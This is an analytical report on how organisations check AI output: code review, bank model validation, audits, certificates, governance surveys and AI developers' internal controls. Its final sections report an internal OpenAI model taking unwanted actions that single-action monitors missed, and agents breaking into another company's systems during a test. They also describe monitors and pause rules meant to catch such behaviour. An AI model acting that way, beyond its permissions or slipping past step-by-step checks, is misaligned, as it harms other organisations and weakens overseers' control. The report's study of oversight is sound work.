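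Reverts and quick fixes are a crude measure of quality, so they do not show that the lost human review was worthless. They miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The AI reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people used to catch. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, which is about as much as their data can support.

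### Is review the bottleneck?

He and colleagues measured the review queue. After the target took effect, pull requests that the firm had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision, so reviewers seem to have spent the extra time on discussion or left the changes waiting.

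The firm's slowest reviews took even longer after the surge. Before it, 90% of the changes that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved work. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The time for all changes recovered sooner because a growing share of them received no human comment.

This is direct evidence that thorough human review could not keep pace at this firm, although it comes from one company and not from an experiment. The firm still shipped twice as much code per engineer. Review under the old standard was a bottleneck, so managers gave up part of that standard and had people review less of the code.

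*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has a much larger sample but weaker evidence about review. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases (published versions) by only 30%.

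Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. They fitted a model of software production to the figures for autocomplete and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value this far below one means extra code adds little unless people also do more work at the next stage. They describe the model as highly stylised and do not claim to have identified how software production works.

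Their own figures show that review cannot explain most of the shrinkage, because much of it happens before a reviewer sees anything.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

With autocomplete, nearly the whole drop comes before the developer opens a pull request. Developers may have written longer code for the same purpose, or spent their time working out how the pieces fitted together. With agents, there is a real gap between pull requests and releases. Slow review could contribute to it, but so could testing, a fixed release schedule, or a habit of putting more changes into each release.

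The limit may also lie outside software firms. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several app stores but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months. Their results are consistent with a review bottleneck, but to show one exists they would need to measure how long changes wait for review, or whether releases rise when a firm adds reviewers.

### How often reviewers catch AI errors

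Neither study reports the catch rate, the number that mattered most in the example of the letters. Measuring it requires outputs with known errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, where only 13.6% of the paid testers rejected the dangerous command. But those testers were approving an agent's actions rather than checking finished work.

For evidence from outside software, He and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which knowledge workers who used AI performed worse on tasks beyond what the model could do well. If they had recognised and ignored the model's bad answers, they should have done about as well as without it. The experiment is only indirect evidence on review, since the participants were doing the tasks, not checking someone else's work. It also dates from 2023, although the journal version appeared in 2026, and newer models make different mistakes.

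Gaube and colleagues conclude from the wider research that the conditions for effective human oversight are not yet understood. They point out that reviewers can add errors as well as miss them. In the retailer's first month, 950 of the 1,000 letters were right. If reviewers wrongly changed 2% of those, they would create 19 errors while removing 40. A test of reviewers should therefore include correct outputs too, and count how many the reviewers wrongly change.

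The software company relied increasingly on AI reviewers, which don't get tired and can read every change. But two AI reviewers may miss the same kinds of errors. If each catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²) when their misses are unrelated, but only 60% when they miss the same errors.

Research on scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers' criticisms overlap more than human reviewers' do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, with the help of 45 expert scientists. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers and 5.1% for a human paired with an AI reviewer.

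Three AI reviewers together found fault with 83% of the parts of papers that a human panel had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers made, 81.8% were correct. An organisation with a human reviewer would therefore probably gain more from adding an AI reviewer than one with an AI reviewer would gain from adding a second. These figures measure agreement between reviewers, not the share of errors they found, because nobody knows how many faults the papers contained.

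*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of people who worked with AI reviews in a trial at AAAI-26, an AI research conference. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But 49.4% thought the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. These are opinions, and some came from authors judging criticism of their own papers.

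### The dispute over sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026 Amazon appeared to have chosen senior sign-off to deal with faulty AI-assisted code. Its shopping site and app had gone down for nearly six hours that month after what the company called an erroneous "software code deployment". The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described an internal briefing note that listed "novel GenAI usage" without fully established safeguards among the contributing factors. The note did not specify which incidents the meeting would discuss.

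The newspaper also reported that the senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote in an email that the company's weekly retail technology meeting would help to introduce new safeguards (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*, Fortune). One safeguard would require junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer sign off AI-assisted changes.

Amazon told Fortune that no such requirement existed. It also said that the meeting was a regular one, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In a published statement, Amazon said that the cause of the one incident involving AI tools was "unrelated to AI", and that the company's systems had let an engineering team's error spread more widely than it should have.

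That wording is hard to reconcile with another part of the company's account. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports Amazon's explanation that an engineer followed inaccurate advice inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* quotes the company as saying that an AI agent inferred that advice. If so, AI contributed to the error, even if poor limits on the error's spread caused more of the damage. A rule that covered only AI-written code would not have caught the error, because a person acted on the agent's advice.

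Outsiders cannot tell whether AI caused the outages. Amazon says it has no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, it has released no data that would let anyone check. The reported briefing is good evidence that somebody inside the company connected AI use with the outages. It is weaker evidence of how many outages AI caused, because its list of contributing factors was drawn up before a meeting and did not come from an investigation.

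The sign-off rule is equally uncertain, because Treadwell's email may have described a proposal that Amazon never adopted or that only some teams followed. A few weeks earlier, Amazon had publicly listed a different human check, "mandatory peer review for production access", among the safeguards it added after an interruption at its cloud business. That review controls who may access live systems. Press reports linked the interruption to Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro, but the company said such incidents could happen with any developer tool.

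The reported rule spread faster than the denial. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as fact. Wharton's article did too, and advised companies to require senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. That may be good advice, but a firm that adopts it because it believes Amazon did would be copying a practice Amazon says it does not have.

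Suppose a firm adopted such a rule, and one senior engineer signed off the work of five others, spending 15 minutes on each change. This would take about 80 minutes of each working day at the output that He and colleagues recorded in early 2025, and nearly three hours at the output of April 2026, even before allowing for longer changes. The firm could limit the rule to changes that are hard to reverse or that affect payments, and leave the rest to tests and ordinary review.

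### Informal checks in small businesses

Many small firms have no senior engineer to approve AI output, but their staff still check it. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. At most of these firms, AI use began with workers' own experiments rather than a company programme.

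The workers said that making a draft good enough to defend to a client was usually harder than producing it. Abdulhamid and colleagues call this effort "release work". Workers checked drafts against the standards of their field before sending them. When the AI tool's references were unusable, they had to trace the claims to a source themselves. They also kept some tasks away from AI, which is a kind of informal use-case approval that one person can carry out alone.

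Many of the faults workers looked for were local. AI tools got regulations and institutions wrong, handled local languages and accents badly, or produced unconvincing images of African people and places. Workers rewrote the text, substituted local sources or tried another tool, and they gave up on AI when the repairs took more effort than it saved. A general automated test, or a reviewer in another country, could easily miss such faults.

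These informal checks avoid some weaknesses of formal review. The person who checks the draft often answers to the client for it and has the power not to send it. That person also knows what the client asked for. But a worker who misunderstands a regulation when writing the prompt will probably misunderstand it again when reading the answer, and there may be no colleague to notice. Without a record of what workers corrected, the owner can't tell whether the tool is getting worse. The time spent checking is also easy to overlook, because it lengthens the working day instead of adding a reviewer's salary.

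The study partly supports the functional explanation of why organisations check AI output. These workers had a practical reason to check, since a bad document could lose them a client, and they did so without a formal programme. But the same need did not lead them to set up review committees or sign-off rules, so it explains the checking better than it explains the formal structures that larger organisations build around it.

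The interviews are now three years old and describe early tools. Abdulhamid and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI products. They do not claim the firms are typical of small businesses in either country. The interviewees may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. Their accounts are good evidence of why they check AI output and what they look for, but only a test with known errors could show how much they miss.

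## Independent validation, audit and the evidence that controls work

The retailer's staff cannot tell from their own figures how many wrong refund letters they miss, because the ones they miss look correct to them. If a colleague from another department slips 20 faulty letters into a week's work and the staff catch 12, the retailer has a rough estimate of its catch rate, 60%, from someone with no stake in the result.

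The people who run a system usually know it best, but they have reasons to judge it kindly. The manager who proposed the refund agent promised savings and would have to explain a failure. Her team may also repeat its oversights. If it forgot gift cards when it set up the agent, it will probably forget them again when it writes the tests. A team that picks the cases for its own report can leave out the awkward ones without meaning to deceive anybody.

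Outside reviewers are not automatically better judges. In its 2011 letter on model risk, the Federal Reserve asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It wrote that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A reviewer whose bonus rises with the savings the agent produces has the wrong incentives. One who cannot interpret the test results lacks competence, and one who can only write a memo that nobody has to answer lacks influence.

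### How a bank validates a model

Banks have had years to make this idea routine. Suppose an American bank wants to use a statistical model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. It first records the model in an inventory, along with its owner, purpose, data, version and known limits.

Staff then judge how much depends on the model, which the Federal Reserve calls materiality in its April 2026 guidance. Materiality combines the model's exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, with the importance of its purpose. A model of low materiality may need only an inventory entry and some monitoring. The inventory also helps the bank find models that share a weakness. If three models rely on the same forecast of house prices, an error in that forecast will affect all three.

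Next, people who did not build the model test it. They check whether its assumptions make sense and whether the data resemble the customers it will score. If the model is too complex to follow, they can compare its results with those of another model. They also compare its predictions with what actually happened, which is called outcomes analysis.

Suppose the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default within a year, and 260 did. If each default were independent of the others, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 28 in either direction, so the extra 60 would point to a fault in the model. But a recession can push many borrowers into default together, so the validator has to work out whether the model was wrong or the economy changed. The comparison also leaves out applicants the bank turned away, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

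The validator's findings should lead to limits on use. The bank might allow the model for personal loans under $20,000 and forbid it for small businesses, whose finances were not in its training data. Extending it to small businesses would require further analysis. Validation normally comes before first use, but the guidance allows earlier use when a business need is urgent. In that case the bank should tell users about the model's limitations, and it can restrict the model or watch it more closely. This exception is easy to abuse unless the temporary approval has an end date.

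Once the model is in use, staff keep comparing predictions with results and investigate when the gap passes a set threshold. They may then adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one. A change in products, customers or market conditions is also a reason to validate the model again, even if the model has not changed. If a supplier won't reveal its model's code or data, the bank, or an outside party it hires, still has to learn how the model works in general terms and check its performance.

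The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the risk department is structured, though they still want reviewers independent enough to stay objective. This is reasonable, because a separate department without expertise will approve almost anything. The drawback is that rigour is harder for a board or an examiner to check than a reporting line, because they have to read the work to judge it.

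### Which US guidance is in force

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter, with common guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the parallel bulletin, also withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

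The guidance sets no fixed timetable for revalidation, and the OCC had already said in 2025 that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year. The guidance also defines a model fairly narrowly, as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules.

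The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, but it covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants. For an excluded tool, such as a chatbot that explains the score to the applicant, the agencies tell banks to let their existing risk management determine the controls.

The OCC (2026) filled part of this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", which is only the federal government's new name for AI. One of its six main concerns is "assurance", or evidence that controls continue to work. The OCC disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare the document and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it.

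The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Steptoe also reports the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or when a supplier's update or a new prompt changes how it behaves. According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may borrow from model validation but adapt its frequency and independence to what could go wrong and how fast the system changes. Monitoring may need to cover rare, serious failures as well as average performance.

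Federal guidance covers the validation of conventional models, and the OCC has a list of matters examiners may raise about generative AI, but neither is binding. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own examination questions for AI in September. Federal examiners were already asking banks whether they could track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to unnamed sources in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

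The retailer could adapt the bank routine to its refund agent by keeping its 1,000 old cases as a standing test and rerunning them whenever the supplier changes the model. It should run each case several times, since the agent's answers vary, and add new failures to the test as staff discover them. The validator should keep some cases secret from the team that runs the agent, or the team may adjust the agent to pass the test without making it better at refunds.

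### What internal audit adds

Validators check whether a model works, while internal auditors check how well the organisation validates and controls its models. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, auditors should judge whether validation is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, rather than repeat the validation themselves.

Suppose the retailer requires a person to approve every refund above £200. An auditor would first examine the rule's design, including whether a series of smaller refunds to one customer can avoid it. The auditor would then check whether staff apply the rule, by taking a sample of large refunds and looking for an approval dated before each payment. The sample should come from the payment system, because the approval log would not include refunds that bypassed approval.

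If 5% of large refunds had skipped approval, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1% had, the chance would fall to 45%. An audit of this size is therefore likely to detect a control that staff often ignore, but could easily miss one that fails only occasionally.

Auditors can also test a control by deliberately trying to set it off. Anyone who altered a record and waited for an alarm would have found on the first day that Oswal and Cadeddu's record checker was disconnected.

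Internal auditors still work for the organisation, even if they report to its board, and many of them know more about accounts than about AI. An agent can also start work and do damage between two annual audits. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC's examiners may look for more frequent or more thorough audits of uses that are consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous.

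### What a certificate establishes

Customers and business partners can't usually read a company's internal audit reports, so some companies pay an outside assessor for a certificate to show them. The two best-known certificates for AI cover rather different things.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to manage its AI. An auditor from a certification body reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation meets the standard and follows its own procedures. The certificate does not establish that any particular AI system is accurate, safe or lawful. In principle, the retailer could hold one while its agent made frequent mistakes, as long as it had assessed the risk, decided how to treat it and reviewed the results. The organisation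 also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer needs to check the scope.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. An assessment covers the company's safeguards and tests the agent itself, for example by trying to make it leak data or give false answers. This is closer to what the retailer wants to know before buying an agent. But the agent may behave differently once the retailer adds its own refund policy and payment permissions, or after the supplier's next update. The start-up gains business when more agents qualify, although whoever has to pay claims on bad agents has a reason to want honest tests.

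It is unclear how many organisations hold either certificate. ISO writes standards and leaves certification to separate companies, so no single issuer has a complete list. A total would also be hard to interpret, because it would count a certificate for a whole multinational the same as one for a single product.

Some buyers of outside help seem to care little whether it is neutral. The AAA-ICDR Institute's *The AI Governance Gap* reports a survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Only 11% rated neutrality as a top factor in the credibility of an outside adviser on AI governance, compared with 62% for deep technical understanding. Putting expertise ahead of neutrality is sensible when choosing an adviser, but it is dangerous when choosing an auditor. A firm that sells both services to one client may end up judging its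 own advice.

### How much evidence is enough

Audits and certificates do not settle how much evidence an organisation needs before it lets a system run. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose centring AI governance on this question. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both measure its accuracy at 94%. The first used a randomised introduction that allows comparison with earlier care. It also logs each time a clinician overrides the model, watches for drift, and keeps records that an outsider can check. The second lets clinicians use the model when they like and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah argue that only the first hospital can confidently defend its decision to use the model, although the observed results are identical.

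Srivastava and Sah express the rule as Conf(D | E) > τ(D). Conf(D | E) is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the evidence E justifies the decision D, and τ(D) is a threshold that rises with the harm a mistake could do. If confidence falls short, the organisation should gather more evidence, add other controls or put off the decision. They compare the threshold to the standard of proof in a criminal trial and want organisations to set it beforehand.

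The rule is weak because it presents the confidence score as a concept and doesn't prescribe a way to calculate it, so two committees could read the same file and arrive at different scores. A narrower version is easier to use. Before a trial, the retailer could decide that the agent may continue only if the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of payments are wrong. A random sample of 100 payments with no errors would not be enough, since it only shows that the error rate is probably below 3%. A sample of 300 with no errors would just meet the standard (0.99^300 is about 0.05). Setting the threshold first also stops a manager who finds two errors in 100 payments from deciding afterwards that 2% is acceptable.

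Srivastava and Sah also distinguish between producers of evidence, verifiers who check it and adjudicators who act on it. At the retailer, customer service would produce the refund logs, a validator or auditor would check them, and the governance committee would decide whether the agent continues. Their proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that organisations which divide the work this way make better decisions. This division would not fit the small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses, where one worker often produces the draft, checks it and decides whether to send it. But it does help to identify a common problem, in which the department running a system may supply the figures, vouch for them and chair the meeting that considers them.

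The paper also separates permission to operate from continued funding. The refund agent might be safe enough to run and still save the retailer no money once the reviewers' pay is counted. To judge the savings, the retailer needs to know what refunds would have cost without the agent, which evidence of safety does not show.

### Whether formal structures operate

In the AAA-ICDR Institute's survey, 87% of organisations had formal AI governance principles or policies, but only 22% of respondents said these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% said the structures were good but inconsistently applied, and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice.

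Coverage also varied with the stage of a system's life. During development and testing, 72% of organisations applied governance, but only 37% did so when deciding whether a system was ready to deploy, 44% when monitoring it afterwards and 4% when retiring it. The low deployment figure is surprising because a committee would normally approve or refuse a system at that point, though some respondents may have counted that decision as part of testing. The 4% is also hard to interpret, since many organisations may not have retired an AI system yet. An organisation could also reasonably say it governs a stage whether it runs thorough tests or only collects a signature.

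These are senior leaders' opinions about their own organisations, and the institute has an interest in the subject. It belongs to the American Arbitration Association, which provides dispute resolution services, and it emphasises that 72% of organisations have sought or plan to seek outside guidance on AI governance. Only 6% of respondents picked adequate resources as what most separates effective governance from ineffective, but the institute goes too far in concluding from this that a lack of resources is not the problem. The most popular answer, at 68%, was collaboration between legal, technical and business teams, which requires paid staff time.

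Sedgwick, which manages insurance claims and other risks for companies, surveyed 300 senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies. *AI governance becomes a board mandate as operational reality lags* (Estrada, 2025) reports that 70% said their company had an AI risk committee and 41% a dedicated governance team, but only 14% said it was fully ready for AI deployment. This contrast is weaker evidence of decoupling than it looks, because readiness depends on data, skills and software as well as governance, and a committee that does its job well might be the reason a company admits it is not ready. Several respondents may also have worked for the same company, so 70% of leaders isn't necessarily 70% of companies.

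Senior leaders may not know what happens lower in the organisation. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews at one software company between July and September 2026. Of 65 employees asked about the company's AI policy, 41 knew of none, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and six said they knew it and followed it. Frequent users did only slightly better, with 31 of 36 unaware or unclear. In one group of ten, four people were unsure whether AI could take actions in their work with or without a person's approval.

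Verì does not conclude that the company had a policy or that anybody broke it. The company had commissioned the study, and a colleague interviewed employees who were available and willing to talk. Even so, the answers show a practical problem for any intake process, because employees will not submit a form to comply with a policy they have never heard of.

The surveys fit Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, but they also fit a delay between setting up oversight and changing the work. Most AI committees are only a few years old, and writing a charter takes less time than changing how hundreds of people work. If delay is the explanation, the gap should narrow as the structures age, whereas under decoupling it should persist, because the structure already earns its legitimacy without affecting the work. Distinguishing the two would require surveying the same organisations again after a few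 years. In the AAA-ICDR survey, 20% of respondents saw a significant gap, and a similar share (14%) called their top AI role symbolic in the survey of 351 organisations, so outright decoupling may be less common than patchy execution.

### Whether the structures reduce harm

It is hard to find evidence that AI committees, AI executives or certificates reduce incidents or losses. Even a committee that meets every month and enforces its rules might prevent very little. The closest evidence in the AAA-ICDR survey is that 63% of organisations with extensive AI deployment had a clear process for escalating problems, against 3% of those with limited deployment. The institute presents this as a link between maturity and governance, but it does not show that governance helped any organisation deploy AI safely. Organisations may build an escalation process because wider use gives them more problems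 to escalate, and large organisations can more easily afford both wider use and an escalation process.

Counts of reported incidents can make a company with better monitoring look less safe. If one company has 50 AI incidents in a year and detects 40 of them, while another has 100 and detects ten, the first reports four times as many incidents despite having half as many. Researchers who relied on reported incidents would wrongly conclude that good monitoring causes harm.

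Lawsuits are harder to hide, but counts of them are no easier to interpret. American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The count starts before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few people used the technology. The growth also doesn't show whether companies with better controls faced fewer claims.

Research on individual controls is more advanced. Anthropic measured how many dangerous commands a reviewer and an automatic check each stopped, and He et al. looked for damage at a company where people reviewed a shrinking share of the code. Neither study tested a committee or an executive role.

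A company with many branches could run a fairer test of its oversight. For six months, the retailer might add a new approval step in a randomly chosen half of its regions and leave the others unchanged. An auditor would examine equal-sized random samples of refunds from both groups, without knowing which group each refund came from. If the regions with the new step had fewer wrong payments, the step would be the likely cause, and the retailer could compare the savings with the delay. The randomised rollout in Srivastava and Sah's first hospital tests the diagnostic model, not the hospital's oversight of it.

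This design would not work for rare disasters. If a serious failure happens once in ten years, no company can wait for enough failures to compare two arrangements. It has to rely instead on drills and planted errors, which show whether a control responds but not how much harm it prevents.

### Records that would show a working control

An organisation can find out whether a control has any effect without running an experiment. Much of the evidence can come from records of its ordinary work, if it keeps them. Only 22% of the leaders in the AAA-ICDR survey were very confident that they could produce enough evidence of their AI governance decisions for a regulator, auditor or court.

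| Record | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Proposals and actions that a reviewer refused, sent back or limited, with the reason | Teams may drop weak proposals before anyone sees them |
| Time to decision | The typical wait and the longest waits, for each risk tier | Abandoned proposals disappear from the average, and a very fast decision may mean nobody read the file |
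| Overrides | Outputs that a reviewer changed, and how many of the changes were right; separately, occasions when a manager bypassed a control | Few changes may mean an accurate system or an inattentive reviewer |
| Repeat incidents | Incidents with the same cause as one that staff had reported as fixed | Staff may record the same cause under a new name |
| Closed audit findings | Problems that an auditor retested and found fixed, and the age of those still open | A manager may close a finding by rewriting the policy and leave the practice unchanged |

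Repeat incidents deserve more attention because they show whether an organisation learns. In the AAA-ICDR survey, 33% of organisations had a clear escalation process for AI that misbehaved, while 42% dealt with incidents informally, case by case. Only 28% had a systematic way to feed the lessons back into their governance. If the retailer's staff correct a wrong refund and don't record it, the next person to meet the same fault will treat it as new.

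National Law Review suggests that banks also keep the inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes behind important outputs and actions. A shorter report is more useful for the board. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework mentions exceptions to controls, incidents, compensation to customers and the results of assurance work.

No target for any of these numbers would suit every organisation, and managers given a target will find ways to meet it. A committee told to refuse 10% of proposals could refuse harmless ones. Checking a sample of the decisions is better. Suppose the retailer's committee approves 114 proposals in a year and refuses six. An auditor picks 30 of the approvals at random, studies them closely and concludes that the committee should have refused two. If that rate holds for all 114, the committee let through about eight bad proposals and stopped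 six, assuming its refusals were right. An estimate based on two cases in 30 is rough, and the auditor may be wrong about either of them, but the board would learn more from it than from the committee's charter.

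## How AI developers govern their own use of their models

By the time the retailer buys a model, its developer has tested it and the developer's own staff have probably used it for weeks. Those staff started when people knew less about the model, and they may have given it access to more valuable things, such as the company's source code and the computers that train new models. A wrong refund costs one retailer some money, but a harmful change to a developer's training software could affect later models and everyone who buys them.

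A model with software tools can also do damage during training, before anybody uses it for real work. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, often with such tools, and a program rewards good results. A review before deployment comes too late to prevent this damage, so developers need a check on the training run itself.

### Who approves internal use

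Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

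OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers internal use more explicitly. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must record its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions that would undermine it. The retailer's approval was similarly conditional and lapsed if the supplier replaced the model. The framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight, and it doesn't name the person who approves that use.

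By November OpenAI had a more definite procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computing environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions and the board committee may oversee them, so the document does not guarantee that either body sees every case.

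*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies at the time. Anthropic sent high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

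Under Google DeepMind's policy, when a model reached an "alert threshold", the company would draw up a response plan that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve. The policy named three councils as examples and joined them with "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which had to agree. Because a threshold of this kind measures what a model can do, employees could start using a model that had not reached one without triggering the procedure.

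In all three companies, senior bodies judge the most dangerous cases, much as in the banks and hospitals. Daily internal use is harder to see. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, needed non-public information from each company on how it used and monitored AI internally. The companies then approved which of that information METR could disclose.

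### What the published frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a supporting quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

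Independent oversight was especially weak. Eight of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, documented nothing that earned credit for having an executive risk officer, so the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar post in detail, and three others scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision on steps such as pausing development, or who could veto them.

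Board oversight is one of six headings in the governance part of the assessment, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% on governance overall. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most could have scored much higher by copying what competitors had already promised.

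The scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for commitments without judging their quality, so a board committee that rarely meets might earn as much credit as one that reads every file. Siméon Campos co-wrote the earlier paper that the benchmark came from and is also one of the assessors, so companies that disagree with his idea of good risk management would score badly. The assessment predates the companies' 2026 changes.

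### OpenAI pauses and restores an internal model

OpenAI disclosed the first of those changes on 20 July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which concerns a model designed to work alone for very long periods. A limited group inside the company had been using the model under monitoring when the model began to take unwanted actions that the company's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI paused access, rebuilt the safeguards and restored limited access before it published the account.

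The old controls judged one action at a time, so they could miss harm that built up over several steps, which is the weakness Tallam describes. OpenAI's new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session and alert the user. The company also turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

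Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It did not report the number of replays or the share caught. Safeguards designed after a failure ought to do well on that failure, so a fairer test would use situations the designers had never seen.

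After the monitor stops a session, the user can review it and let the model continue. This is sensible when the alarm is false, but the user wants the work finished, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed how easily people approve dangerous commands. OpenAI did not say who decided to pause or restore the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advisory group or the board committee took part.

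### Training pauses and new security rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards throughout training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

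Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and reduced the permanent permissions held by people and programs. Many research jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to environments that met the new standard.

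OpenAI also set a rule for pausing work. Programs inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

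The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which few controls in other organisations do. An agent could still run for about an hour before anyone stopped it, which is a long time for software. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. This gives research teams with fixed computing budgets a reason to want less monitoring, so it helps that the rule applies to every RL training run and evaluation that uses tools, for models above a set capability level.

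Anthropic announced changes on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It reassigned about 150 engineers, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Moving that many engineers is expensive and probably gets safeguards built sooner. But it does not change who can refuse a training run, and a company can move the engineers back without announcing it when a product deadline approaches.

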